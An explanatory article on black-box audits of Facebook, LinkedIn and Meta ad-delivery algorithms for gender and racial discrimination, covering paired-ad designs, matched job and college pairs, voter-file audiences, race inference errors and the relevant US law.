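# How John Heidemann and co-authors audit ad-delivery algorithms for discrimination

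## Why it is hard to tell who caused an ad's skew

An ad-delivery algorithm decides which people in an advertiser's chosen audience see an ad on a platform such as Facebook or LinkedIn, and at what price. The computer scientists Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann have developed a way for outsiders to test whether such an algorithm discriminates by gender or race. Their tests are black-box audits, which use only what any advertiser can do and see, without access to the platform's code or user data. Imana, the first author of the audits, began them as a doctoral student of Korolova and Heidemann at the University of Southern California, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs*. Imana and Korolova have since moved to Princeton.

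Suppose an employer targets a job ad on Facebook at equal numbers of men and women, but four out of five people who see it are men. Facebook's algorithm may have predicted that men were more likely to click. Or more men than women may have been online that day, or a cosmetics company may have outbid the employer to reach the women. The employer sees only how many men and women were shown the ad, and any of these causes could have produced those numbers.

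The audits avoid this problem by comparing two ads that run at the same time. They measure skew as D, the difference between the two ads in the share of viewers who belong to a given group.

### How an ad reaches people

The advertiser writes the ad, sets a budget, chooses an objective (such as getting as many viewers or clicks as possible), and specifies who may see the ad, which is called targeting. The platform then handles delivery. Each time a user opens the site and there is room for an ad, the platform holds an auction among all the ads whose audience includes that user. It usually places the bids itself, within each advertiser's budget.

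An ad can win an auction without having the highest bid. According to Facebook's documentation at the time, quoted in *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), the winner was the ad with the highest "total value", which combined the bid, the estimated rate at which people would act on the ad, and the ad's quality and relevance to the user. Ads that Facebook considered more relevant also cost less to deliver.

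In a simplified example, an employer will pay $1 per click, and the platform predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Showing the ad is then worth 2 cents to the platform if the user is a man and 1 cent if the user is a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 1.5 cents for every user, the employer wins every auction for a man and loses every auction for a woman. Real auctions are noisier, and the platforms do not publish the details, but a modest difference in predictions can still cause a large difference in who sees the ad.

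Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, sorted the possible causes of skew into four groups:

- **Targeting.** The advertiser may pick an audience that is already uneven, or use options that stand in for gender or race.
- **The platform's optimization.** The algorithm pursues engagement, revenue or advertiser satisfaction, and may learn that a certain picture does well with men. It may also look for people whose background fits the job.
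- **The advertiser's objective.** Under a conversion objective the platform seeks people likely to act on the ad, for instance by clicking through to a site, and groups can differ in how often they do so. A reach objective asks only for as many viewers as possible.
- **Outside factors.** Men and women may be online at different hours, and rival advertisers may bid more for one group than for the other.

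The audits aim to isolate the effect of the platform's optimization, so they have to hold other causes of skew constant. Earlier studies could not do this. Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, searched for 2,184 names and found that ads suggesting an arrest record appeared more often beside names given mainly to Black babies, but could not tell whether the advertiser, Google's algorithm or earlier users' clicks had produced the pattern. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, found that Google showed ads for "$200k+" executive jobs 1,852 times to simulated men and 318 times to simulated women, but said they could not assign responsibility. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias*, found that fewer women than men saw a gender-neutral ad for science and engineering careers, and attributed this to the higher price of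 reaching younger women. Their test did not separate the effect of price from any tendency of the algorithm to show this particular ad to men.

The Google result shows how hard it is to identify a cause. The simulated users had identical browsing histories and differed only in the gender on their settings page, so differences in age or income among them could not have caused the skew. Datta, Datta and colleagues (2018) re-examined the result in *Discrimination in Online Advertising* and still found many possible explanations. The career-coaching firm behind the ads said it had targeted people over 45 with high pay and executive experience, a group with more men than women. Google suggested that other advertisers might have paid more to reach women. The system could also have learned a pattern from past clicks by real men and women, or someone at Google could have set one by hand.

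### The first paired ads

Muhammad Ali and Piotr Sapiezynski of Northeastern University led the 2019 study, with Korolova among the four other authors. The researchers ran ads at the same time, to the same audience, with the same budget and settings, and changed only the content, so rival bids and the mix of people online affected every ad alike. A skew that both ads share could have many causes, but a difference between them, such as 60% men for one and 40% for the other, must come from something responding to their content. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, credit the design to this study and call it the only known approach that isolates the algorithm's role.

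Ali and colleagues first measured the market's effect on its own by running the same Facebook ad at daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at the lowest budgets and under 45% men at the highest. This fits the explanation that women cost more to reach, so ads with small budgets lose the auctions for them. It also means that an auditor who compares ads with different budgets can blame the algorithm for a skew that the market caused, so the researchers kept the budget fixed in all later experiments, typically at $20 a day.

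The researchers next ran two deliberately stereotypical ads, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics, with identical targeting. The bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% men on average, and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% women. When the researchers reduced both ads to a blank picture and a link, the audiences were 48% and 40% men, respectively. Adding back the headline and text changed little, but adding back the picture restored nearly all of the gap.

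This did not yet settle whether the algorithm had assessed the ads in advance or had only followed the first viewers' clicks. Two further experiments addressed that question. In the first, the researchers let the ads run for about six and a half hours and then swapped the pictures. Within an hour the proportions of men and women had reversed, while the rates at which each gender clicked had not changed significantly. In the second, they took five pictures likely to interest men and five likely to interest women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. All the ads had the same headline, text and link. When the ads were targeted at all adult Facebook users in the United States, the audience was about 58% men for the "male" pictures and 44% for the "female" ones. Viewers could not see any difference between the ads, so their responses could not explain the gap.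 An automated system must have analyzed the images and steered the ads accordingly, which is the study's strongest evidence that the platform itself can cause skew.

The researchers then tested ads for jobs and housing, where discrimination has legal consequences. They advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five different pictures, to a single audience drawn from public voter records, which let them estimate race from location. The audience that saw the lumberjack ads was over 90% male and over 70% white. The audience for the janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. Supermarket cashier ads reached an audience that was 85% female, and taxi job ads reached one that was 75% Black. The researchers ran each housing ad to two audiences, with the races swapped between regions, so that they would not mistake local tastes in property for racial skew. The estimated share of white viewers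 ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale.

Ali and colleagues cautioned that their results might not hold for other lumberjack ads, and they did not call skew wrong in itself. They also ran the job ads with the objective of getting clicks, so Facebook could say that it had given the advertiser what the advertiser requested. Facebook could not say this about the ads with transparent pictures, which ran under the reach objective, but those ads did not advertise jobs.

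### Why qualification matters in law

Facebook could also have made a stronger argument, that the skew reflected differences in qualifications. Lumberjacks and nurses need different training. If a larger share of the men than of the women in the audience had worked in forestry, an algorithm looking for suitable applicants would show men more of the lumberjack ads, and the 2019 design could not distinguish that from stereotyping. To remove this defence, the 2021 audit paired jobs that require the same qualifications but employ men and women in different proportions.

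The strength of this defence depends on US employment law, chiefly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Its clause on advertising, in the U.S. Code's *Other unlawful employment practices* (2023), forbids employers, unions, employment agencies and joint training committees from publishing a job ad that indicates a preference based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. There is an exception where religion, sex or national origin, but not race, is a "bona fide occupational qualification" for the job. Under guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), sex qualifies only because of the "peculiar requirements of the particular job".

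Imana and colleagues think the platform would likely defend itself with this exception, which they describe as covering requirements necessary to carry out a job. The exception's wording looks narrower, because sex itself has to be the qualification, as it might be for an actor playing a woman. It does not obviously cover a qualification that more men than women happen to hold, such as a forestry certificate.

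The defence fits better under another part of Title VII, the doctrine of disparate impact. According to FindLaw, the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) that a practice which disproportionately excludes a minority group is illegal, even without intent to discriminate, unless it relates to job performance. An algorithm that selected for relevant experience might pass that test, but one that copied the existing gender balance of a workforce would be much less likely to. An audit that controls for qualification is therefore useful under either reading of the law.

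Disparate impact is now in dispute. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion against the doctrine as the government has applied it under Title VII. The office considers such liability unconstitutional because it overemphasizes traits like race at the outset of employment decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson respond that the opinion mischaracterizes how the standard of proof works, in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the federal employment commission is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines on the subject. The opinion does not change the statute,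 and private plaintiffs can still sue, as Zheliabovskii (2026) noted in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*.

It is also uncertain whether any of this applies to ad platforms. In their 2018 analysis, Datta and colleagues thought that a general platform like Google's was probably not an "employment agency", so Title VII's advertising clause did not cover it. They saw more scope for liability under the Fair Housing Act, whose ban on discriminatory ads applies to everyone, and under state laws against aiding discrimination. Kim took a different view of Title VII in *Manipulating Opportunity*, arguing that technology companies may be liable when they cause discriminatory effects.

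Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects platforms from liability for content that other people create. Facebook relied on it in earlier litigation, saying that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads." A platform loses this protection if it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Courts have applied the protection to Craigslist, which only carried its users' housing ads, but not to a roommate-matching site that required its users to state their sex and sexual orientation. When Ali and colleagues wrote in 2019, no court had directly considered whether Section 230 covers ad delivery.

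Datta and colleagues argued that a platform loses its immunity if it steers ads toward or away from a protected group without explicit instructions from the advertiser. On that view, the legal and empirical questions both depend on who caused the skew. But an employer who chooses clicks as an ad's objective has, perhaps unknowingly, asked for whatever imbalance the clicks bring, and Imana and colleagues accept that responsibility may then be unclear. They add that the platform still decides how to carry out the request, and that it may have a duty to prevent the skew or to stop offering such objectives for job ads.

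## Choosing two ads that differ only in what the algorithm has learned

An ordinary advertiser cannot see which users have the right training or experience, so in the 2021 audit Imana and colleagues controlled for qualifications by looking for pairs of jobs with similar requirements. Anyone in the audience would then be equally qualified or unqualified for both. The proportions of men and women also had to differ clearly between the two employers' existing workforces, a difference known as de facto skew.

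A biased algorithm can reproduce the de facto skew. Platforms train their algorithms on past behavior, and if mostly men have responded to an employer's earlier ads, the algorithm may predict that men will respond to the next one. An algorithm that considered only qualifications should treat the two ads the same. The auditors can use the workforce figures to predict, before running the ads, which one will reach more men if the algorithm is biased.

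### The three pairs of jobs

For delivery drivers, the researchers chose Domino's, a pizza chain, and Instacart, a grocery delivery service. They reported that 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. The Instacart figure comes from a 2019 NPR story, republished by WHYY as *Why suburban moms are delivering your groceries*. In it, the company said that women made up more than 50% of its "shoppers", who both pick and deliver the groceries. In a national survey in July 2025, the share was 61% (Instacart, 2026).

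The Domino's figure is less reliable. It comes from a 2018 pay-gap report on the chain's British investor website, about a company called Sheermans Limited. The Modern Slavery Statement Registry's *Organisations covered in DOMINO'S PIZZA GROUP PLC group statement* (2025) lists Sheermans as part of the UK business, but the audit's ads were for jobs in North Carolina. The researchers used the figure only to decide which ads to run, not to measure who saw them, so an error in it could not have made Facebook show an ad to more men. But if half of Domino's drivers in North Carolina were women, the algorithm would have had less of an imbalance to learn, and the audit might have missed a bias that a better pair of ads would have exposed.

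The software engineering jobs were at Netflix and the chip company Nvidia. Women held 35% of technical jobs at Netflix, according to the company's 2021 report. At Nvidia, they made up 19% of all employees and as little as 14% of technical employees, according to third-party data. Men are the majority at both companies, but the method requires only that the gender ratios differ.

For sales associate jobs, the researchers paired Reeds Jewelers with Leith Automotive, a car dealer. They had no figures for either company, so they relied on federal statistics. From these, they report that women fill 62% of sales jobs in jewelry stores and 17.9% in car dealerships. The table they cite breaks employment down by industry, so these percentages may cover all employees, not just sales staff.

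### Why the two shares should match

Imana and colleagues explain the logic using three groups of people. A is the audience the advertiser targets. Q is the part of A that the platform's algorithm treats as qualified for the job. O is the part of Q that is online while the ad runs. Both ads have the same A because the auditor targets them at the same people, the same Q because the jobs have similar requirements, and the same O because the ads run at the same time.

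Let *o* be the share of women in O, the qualified people who were online, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the shares of women among the two ads' viewers. If the algorithm does not discriminate, *s*₁ and *s*₂ should both equal *o*. The auditor doesn't know *o*, because only the platform knows who was online. But if both shares equal *o*, they also equal each other, and the auditor can check whether *s*₁ = *s*₂ from the delivery reports.

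Suppose that 45% of the qualified people online are women. An unbiased algorithm should show both ads to audiences that are about 45% women. If instead women make up 35% of the Domino's ad's viewers and 55% of the Instacart ad's, D is 20 percentage points, and the audience of at least one ad doesn't match the mix of qualified people online.

The researchers later applied the same reasoning to race. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann give the example of two college ads whose audiences are both 60% Black, although the advertiser targeted equal numbers of Black and white people. Rival bids or the mix of people online could explain that figure, and because it is the same for both ads, the auditors infer no skew.

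That makes the test cautious, but it detects only differences in how an algorithm treats two similar opportunities, so it misses bias that affects both equally. An algorithm that steered every driving job toward men, whoever the employer, would produce two equally male audiences and a D of zero, so a D of zero does not rule out bias.

Q is also hard to control because it depends on the algorithm's estimate of who is qualified. The auditor can choose two jobs with the same requirements but cannot make the algorithm apply them equally. If it rated men as better qualified for Domino's and women as better qualified for Instacart, Q would differ between the ads. Such a rating would itself be a bias, provided the jobs really have the same requirements.

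### What the auditors hold equal

Each ad in the 2021 audit had a total budget of $50 and ran for a full day or until the money ran out. The two ads in a pair had the same objective, automated bidding and single-image format, and the researchers paid each time the platform showed an ad. They switched off options that would have let the platform show the ads beyond the chosen audience or on other sites. They also ran the pairs for different occupations at different times so that the pairs would not compete with each other.

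Both jobs in a pair were in the same area, because people differ in how willing they are to move for work. The delivery and sales jobs were in North Carolina, where the audience lived, and both software jobs were in the San Francisco area.

Ali and colleagues had found that a picture alone could produce most of the gender gap between two ads, so the job ads showed a company logo or a photograph of its offices. The LinkedIn ads had generic headlines, but the Facebook delivery and sales ads used phrases adapted from the real job descriptions, such as "Become a driver at Domino's and deliver pizza". Because some of these words might have appealed more to men or to women, the researchers also ran a version of the Facebook software ads with generic headlines and got similar results. The USC Information Sciences Institute's *Research Outputs from Auditing for Discrimination in Job Ad Delivery*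 lists the individual ads, so readers can judge their neutrality.

### Adapting the rules to colleges

For the 2024 audit, the researchers needed pairs of colleges that offered similar opportunities but enrolled different proportions of Black and white students, so they matched for-profit colleges with public ones. According to US Department of Education data from 2022, Black students made up 25% of enrollment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public colleges. For-profit colleges have also historically aimed their recruitment disproportionately at racial minorities, so an algorithm trained on past interactions could have learned to associate their ads with Black users.

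In place of job requirements, the researchers used admission rates. They kept four-year colleges that accepted roughly half or more of their applicants, so that few people in the audience would be qualified for one college but not the other. The colleges also had to offer part-time degrees online, which makes distance from campus less important. Each needed at least 5,000 students, an active page on Meta's platform and current ad campaigns there, because the algorithm can only reproduce a pattern if it has data on the college.

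Three for-profit and nine public colleges passed. The researchers ranked the for-profit colleges by how far Black students outnumbered white students, and the public colleges by how far white students outnumbered Black students. They then matched colleges by their positions in the two lists.

| For-profit college | Black / white students | Admission rate | Public college | Black / white students | Admission rate |
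|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strayer University | 79% / 13% | 100% | Colorado State University | 7% / 64% | 98% |
| American InterContinental University | 29% / 26% | 100% | Fort Hays State University | 2% / 50% | 91% |
| Monroe College | 42% / 3% | 49% | Arizona State University | 7% / 58% | 73% |

Strayer and Colorado State provide the clearest test because the racial makeup of their students differs greatly while their admission rates are almost identical. American InterContinental has nearly equal numbers of Black and white students, so an algorithm has less to learn from its enrollment. Monroe and Arizona State have the least similar admission rates.

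Each ad had a $50 budget and ran for 24 hours. The ads showed a campus or a logo, with no faces, and their headlines about enrolling in an online degree differed only in the college's name.

The researchers also chose three private universities whose marketing or recruitment had drawn legal scrutiny, and compared them with the same public colleges. They paired DeVry University (26% Black, 44% white) with Colorado State, Grand Canyon University (16% Black, 48% white) with Fort Hays State, and Keiser University (19% Black, 30% white) with Arizona State. White students outnumber Black students at all three private universities, so the contrast in enrollment is weaker. The researchers used these pairs to test whether Meta steers ads for such colleges toward Black users, even if the colleges have since changed how they recruit.

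### Are the qualifications really equal?

Imana and colleagues judged the qualifications from the kind of job, without measuring them in the people they targeted. They acknowledge that without users' profiles they cannot test directly whether equally qualified men and women see an ad at equal rates.

The two conditions for choosing a pair can also conflict, because the gender imbalance that makes a pair useful can create a real difference in experience. If women fill fewer than one in five sales jobs at car dealerships, then most people who have sold cars are men. An employer might reasonably prefer someone with that experience, and an algorithm looking for such people would find more men for Leith and, by the same reasoning, more women for Reeds. Software engineers at a chip company and at a streaming service may need different backgrounds too. The objection is weakest for delivery drivers,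 a job that the researchers class as low-skilled, although Instacart's workers also have to choose the groceries.

Interest in a job is separate from qualification for it. The women WHYY quotes valued Instacart's flexible hours, which several of them fitted around raising children. More women than men might therefore want the job even if both could do it equally well, and an algorithm that predicted this correctly would show women more of the ads. Imana and colleagues reply that such predictions do not reflect qualifications, and so may be unlawful even if they increase engagement. On this view, the audit is meant to catch skew caused by differences in interest, among other things. Anyone who thinks platforms should be allowed to act on real differences in interest will find the same skew less damning.

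This problem is worse for colleges because they differ in price, academic ranking and reputation. Imana and colleagues concede in the education audit that family or social ties to alumni, and familiarity with a college's brand, could affect how relevant an ad is to someone. They tried to limit these effects by avoiding elite colleges and by targeting a large random sample of people in states unrelated to the colleges' locations. The choice of states deals with local ties, but a larger sample does not remove a difference that exists across the whole population. For example, if for-profit colleges have advertised more to Black Americans for years, Black Americans everywhere may know them better.

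The researchers argue that a fair algorithm should show both ads to a similar racial mix, regardless of how good the colleges are. They also argue that the platform would have to justify a significant racial difference under the doctrine of disparate impact. Their argument better supports asking Meta to explain such a difference than concluding that it has no legitimate explanation.

Each ad also linked to its own college's site for online programs, because the researchers wanted anyone who clicked to reach a real opportunity. If the algorithm uses the content of those sites, that content may contribute to the skew along with the college's name.

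### Early clicks and rival bids

Marketing researchers call this phenomenon "divergent delivery", which Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, equate with the skewed delivery that Ali and colleagues described. In their example, a landscaper tests an ad about beauty against one about saving water. The platform shows each ad to the people it expects to respond, so the landscaper cannot tell whether one ad was more persuasive or reached keener customers. This steering ruins the marketer's experiment, but it is exactly what an auditor is trying to measure.

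Some of the steering may develop during the campaign. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes how early responses can lead a platform to send different ads to different users. If the first few people to click on the Domino's ad happened to be men, the algorithm might look for more men, and the ad's audience could become skewed by chance. This is one reason to repeat each pair on several audiences, as the audits did, since luck should not favor the same ad every time. But if there are consistent differences in who clicks on each ad, the skew would recur, and comparing the two ads would not show whether the algorithm learned those differences during the campaign or before it. The 2019 study used transparent pictures to show that Facebook could steer ads without relying on viewers' responses, but it did not show how much of the skew in a job ad arises that way.

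In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in 181,890 tests advertisers had run on Meta. Four of the five authors work for Meta, one part-time, and they had user data that outsiders lack. Even when the competing ads had the same objective, target audience, budget and bids, their viewers often differed. In tests with a conversion objective, 32% of the comparisons of viewers' characteristics showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 5% expected by chance. For awareness objectives, which include reach, the figure was 18%.

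Burtch and colleagues found no evidence of the imbalance in 20 awareness tests that also used single still images and showed each ad about once per person. This helps the auditors' case because it suggests that two different ads can reach the same mix of people and that the design does not always produce a skew. But it also suggests that matching the audience, budget and bids may not be enough. Meta's system for spreading out an ad's budget can show two ads at different times of day, when different people are online, even if both campaigns start together. O would then differ between the ads. Imana and colleagues do not mention any limit on how often one person could see an ad in the 2021 audit.

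Competition is a harder problem because the same rival bids can affect the two ads in a pair unequally. Suppose rivals bid 1 cent to reach a man and 2 cents to reach a woman, and the platform values one job ad at 2.5 cents for every user and the other at 1.5 cents. The first ad wins auctions for both men and women, while the second wins only those for men, even though the platform values each ad equally for both genders. Ali and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran one ad with different budgets. Equal budgets do not prevent this effect if the platform rates one ad higher overall.

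Using several pairs is the best answer to this objection. If women cost more to reach, the less valued ad will always skew toward men. But this would explain a skew that followed the existing workforce in all three occupations only if the platform had valued the ads for Domino's, Nvidia and Leith less than the ads paired with them, which is possible but would be quite a coincidence.

### Asking the platform for its scores

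Even a perfectly matched pair of ads cannot show which part of the ad-delivery algorithm caused a skew. The cause could be how the algorithm predicts who will respond, how the platform bids on the advertiser's behalf, or when it shows the ads. Repeating the experiment is also slow and expensive, since the 2021 audit took several months to prepare and cost close to $5,000.

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2022) proposed in *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* that platforms give vetted researchers access to relevance scores, which predict how likely each user is to engage with an ad. They had in mind laws such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to give outside researchers access but does not specify a technical method.

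Under the proposal, an auditor uploads an ad and separate lists of people from each demographic group. The platform calculates a relevance score for every person, holding temporary factors such as the time of day constant. It then counts how many people in each group received each score, adds random noise to the counts and returns them to the auditor, who compares the groups. Nobody has to buy an ad, so rival bids and differences in who is online do not affect the result. The auditor can also recruit volunteers who report their own qualifications, so there is no need to infer them from a job title.

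For job ads, the researchers would compare only people qualified for the job. If 30% of qualified men and 22% of qualified women receive the top score, the gap for that score is 8 percentage points. The auditor finds the largest such gap across all scores and groups and checks whether it exceeds a limit set in advance.

The noise protects users, because a high score for an ad about disability insurance, for instance, could reveal something about a person's health. It satisfies a standard called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect what the auditor sees. If *D*₁ and *D*₂ are two sets of data that differ by one person, and *M* is the process that produces the noisy counts, then for any set of possible results *S*:

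Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but requires more noise, so the auditor needs a larger sample. For the fairness test the researchers studied, they calculated that the sample would have to be about 4 times as large with typical settings, and at most 6.34 times as large.

The main drawback is that the auditor has to trust the platform. A black-box audit uses the real system, but here the platform could return relevance scores from a different algorithm. The researchers call honest cooperation a strong assumption, but argue that legal penalties and reputational risk would discourage cheating, and they cite the consequences Volkswagen faced for violating emissions rules. The scores would also cover only one part of delivery, so an auditor could find them balanced and still miss a skew that came from the platform's bidding or the timing of its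 ads.

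## Working out who saw the ads from voter records

To calculate D, an auditor has to know how many of each ad's viewers belong to each group. Facebook reports viewers' gender and age to any advertiser, but not their race. At the time of the 2021 audit, LinkedIn reported viewers' locations, job titles, industries and companies, but not their gender.

Both platforms report where viewers are. They also let advertisers build a custom audience by uploading a list of people, whom the platform matches to its accounts. In 2019, Ali and colleagues combined these two features so that they could infer a viewer's race from the viewer's location. The later audits adapted their method.

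### Reading gender and race from location

To measure gender on LinkedIn, Imana and colleagues took these steps:

1. They obtained North Carolina's public voter file, which lists each voter's name, zip code, county, gender, race and age.
2. They divided the state's counties into two halves.
3. They took only men from the first half and only women from the second, in roughly equal numbers.
4. They uploaded the names to LinkedIn and ran both ads in a pair to the accounts it matched.
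5. They added up each ad's impressions, or showings, in each half of the counties.

An impression in the first half should have gone to a man, because the audience included no women from there, and an impression in the second half should have gone to a woman. The researchers never learned which individuals saw an ad. They used the same kind of audience on Facebook for consistency, although they could take gender directly from Facebook's report.

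To infer viewers' race, the education audit relied on Meta's breakdown by media market. These markets are sets of counties that the ratings company Nielsen defined as sharing similar television and radio stations. Imana and colleagues put Raleigh, Wilmington and two other markets in one group, and Charlotte, Greensboro and Greenville–New Bern in another. Each audience contained 15,000 Black voters from one group and 15,000 white voters from the other.

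In a sample report from the education audit, Meta listed 712 viewers in Raleigh, 256 in Greenville–Spartanburg and 178 in Wilmington, a total of 1,146 in the first group. The second group had 562 in Charlotte, 386 in Greensboro and 229 in Greenville–New Bern, a total of 1,177. If the audience's Black voters all came from the first group, about 49% of the viewers in both groups were Black.

The researchers used equal numbers of Black and white voters so that their own ads would not discriminate, although the method does not require this.

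### Swapping the groups

Using location this way can make an effect of location look like an effect of gender. Suppose Domino's has more branches in the first half of the counties, and the algorithm shows its ad more often there. Everyone in the audience from those counties is a man, so Domino's would appear to reach more men even if the algorithm ignored gender.

The researchers therefore built flipped audiences, which take women from the first half of the counties and men from the second. Simple algebra illustrates why this helps. Let *r* be the part of D that comes from gender or race, and *l* the part that comes from place:

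D in the original audience = *r* + *l*

D in the flipped audience = *r* − *l*

The average of the two is *r*, and half the difference between them is *l*. If D is 10 percentage points in the first audience and 2 in the second, then *r* is 6 points and *l* is 4. If D is 5 points in one and −5 in the other, *r* is 0 and the skew is due entirely to place. This calculation works only if the two effects add together and place matters equally in both audiences. The researchers reported D for each audience separately instead of averaging, so readers can check whether a skew keeps its direction after the swap.

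Location affects *l* only if it affects the two ads differently, but it can still greatly change a single ad's figures. In another experiment, Imana and colleagues used whole states instead of media markets, pairing Black voters from Florida with white voters from North Carolina. About 52% of the viewers of one for-profit college's ad were Black. When the researchers swapped the states, the figure rose to 70%. They suspected that people use the platform differently in the two states, which only Meta could confirm. Comparing the ad with a public college's ad allows for such swings, but the researchers still warned that using states adds variation.

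The researchers also generally used a fresh partition for each run, which is a different set of voters chosen by the same rules. The platform may store who clicked in one run, so a second run with the same people could partly repeat the first result instead of testing it independently. For the same reason, the researchers tried out their education ads on people they left out of the real experiments.

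Small audiences make it practical to use fresh partitions. Ali and colleagues used up all the suitable voters to build two separate audiences of 800,000, whereas the education audit's smaller group of markets contained enough Black voters for about 46 partitions. However, Imana and colleagues note that ad-delivery algorithms also use the behavior of "similar" users, so what an algorithm learns from one audience may still affect delivery to a fresh one.

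### Missing and misplaced viewers

Most of the people on the uploaded lists did not end up in the audience. LinkedIn matched about 12% of the names, so a list of 900,000 voters produced an audience of roughly 104,000. Facebook did not disclose its match rates. Its upload tool displayed a warning that names alone would match too few people, so the researchers added zip codes.

LinkedIn had only first and last names to match, so it could pick the wrong person. A John Smith in the first half of the counties might share his name with a John Smith in the second half. If LinkedIn matched the second man, the auditors would count him as a woman. They would also miscount the gender of a voter who moved from one half to the other. Such errors mix men and women together in both ads' results, which tends to shrink D. They are a particular concern for an audit that finds no skew on LinkedIn, since Facebook's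 gender figures do not depend on location.

About 10% of the ad delivery in Ali and colleagues' race experiments went to people outside the media markets they had selected, perhaps because those people were traveling or had moved since registering to vote. The researchers could not infer these viewers' race. The proportion stayed fairly steady whatever they advertised, so this gap probably did not bias comparisons between ads.

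LinkedIn also withheld the location when two or fewer people in a county saw an ad. In one of the 2021 audiences, this left between 31% and 44% of each ad's impressions without a usable location. The Domino's ad had 806 impressions. The auditors could assign 241 to men and 233 to women, leaving 332 unknown. Imana and colleagues assumed that the gender mix is the same across counties, and reasoned that the missing impressions therefore did not significantly distort their conclusions.

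The cutoff could still affect the comparison. If one ad reached four women in each of ten counties and the other reached two in each, LinkedIn would report 40 women for the first ad and none for the second. Hiding counties is thus more likely to exaggerate a large skew than to conceal it, but it also shrinks the sample, which makes a small skew harder to detect.

### Whom the matched voters represent

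The people who remain are registered voters whose details match an account and who still live roughly where the voter file lists them. That excludes noncitizens, people who never registered and people who use a different name online. Both ads go to the same matched people, so these exclusions do not by themselves create a skew between the ads. But the size of the skew could differ among the excluded people or in another state.

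The audits also use few demographic categories. Like the voter file, the gender audits include only men and women. The race audits compare only Black and white voters, who made up 93% of the 7.6 million people in the file that Ali and colleagues used.

Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, make the related point that the leading audit methods leave out people with missing demographic data. They studied a state agency's campaign on Google Ads, where Google labels some users' gender as "unknown". These users are more likely to be non-binary or to have little online activity, which is associated with lower socioeconomic status. People absent from a voter file are not the same group as Google's unknown users, but there is little reason to think they are a random sample of the population either.

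### Inferring race where voter files omit it

Only a few US states include race in their public voter files, so auditors can use the method only in states like North Carolina and Florida. In 2025, Imana and colleagues examined whether auditors in other states could build their audiences by inferring race.

They used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates a person's race from their surname and where they live. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta also uses BISG to estimate race in the Variance Reduction System, its tool for evening out who sees housing, job and credit ads.

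Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. One of them lives in a neighborhood that is home to 3 in every 10,000 of the state's Black residents and 1 in every 10,000 of its white residents. The odds that this person is Black are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. An auditor who accepts any probability above 50% will label the person Black, but one who requires 90% will leave them out.

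Many of these labels are wrong. The researchers applied the 50% threshold to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew and calculated the false discovery rate for each label, which is the share of people given that label who do not belong to the group. Among people BISG labeled Black, about 47% were white and 3% belonged to other groups. Among those it labeled white, 14% were Black and 3% belonged to other groups.

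An audience of 15,000 people labeled Black and 15,000 labeled white would therefore contain 9,621 Black people, 19,460 white people and about 900 others. The auditor would think the audience was evenly split, when only about a third of it was Black.

### How wrong labels hide a skew

To see how these errors affect an audit, the researchers modeled delivery with two numbers. The delivery rate, *R*, is the share of the audience that sees an ad when there is no skew. The skew parameter, *S*, changes the first ad's rate to *R* × *S* for the disadvantaged group and *R* × (2 − *S*) for the advantaged one. There is no skew when *S* is 1, and when it is below 1, too few people in the disadvantaged group see the ad. The second ad has no skew, so its rate is *R* for both groups.

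The researchers proved two theorems about this model. If *S* is 1, inference errors do not create a false skew, because they affect both ads equally. If *S* is anything else, the auditor underestimates the skew. Both results hold on average, so two equally treated ads can still look different by chance.

In the researchers' example, the audience has 30,000 people, *R* is 0.065 and *S* is 0.87. If the auditor knows everyone's true race, the first ad reaches 15,000 × 0.065 × 0.87 = 848 Black people and 15,000 × 0.065 × 1.13 = 1,102 white people. The second ad reaches 975 people of each race. *Z*, which compares *D* with the differences that chance would produce, is 4.07, far above the 1.64 needed for statistical significance.

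When the auditor uses BISG labels, the first ad appears to reach 976 Black people and 1,065 white people. Z falls to 1.39, so the real skew is no longer statistically significant.

| How the auditor counts race | First ad, Black / white viewers | Second ad, Black / white viewers | D | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 848 / 1,102 | 975 / 975 | 6.5 points | 4.07 |
| Inferred race | 976 / 1,065 | 975 / 975 | 2.2 points | 1.39 |
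| Inferred race, corrected | 544 / 1,429 | 625 / 1,265 | 5.5 points | 3.73 |

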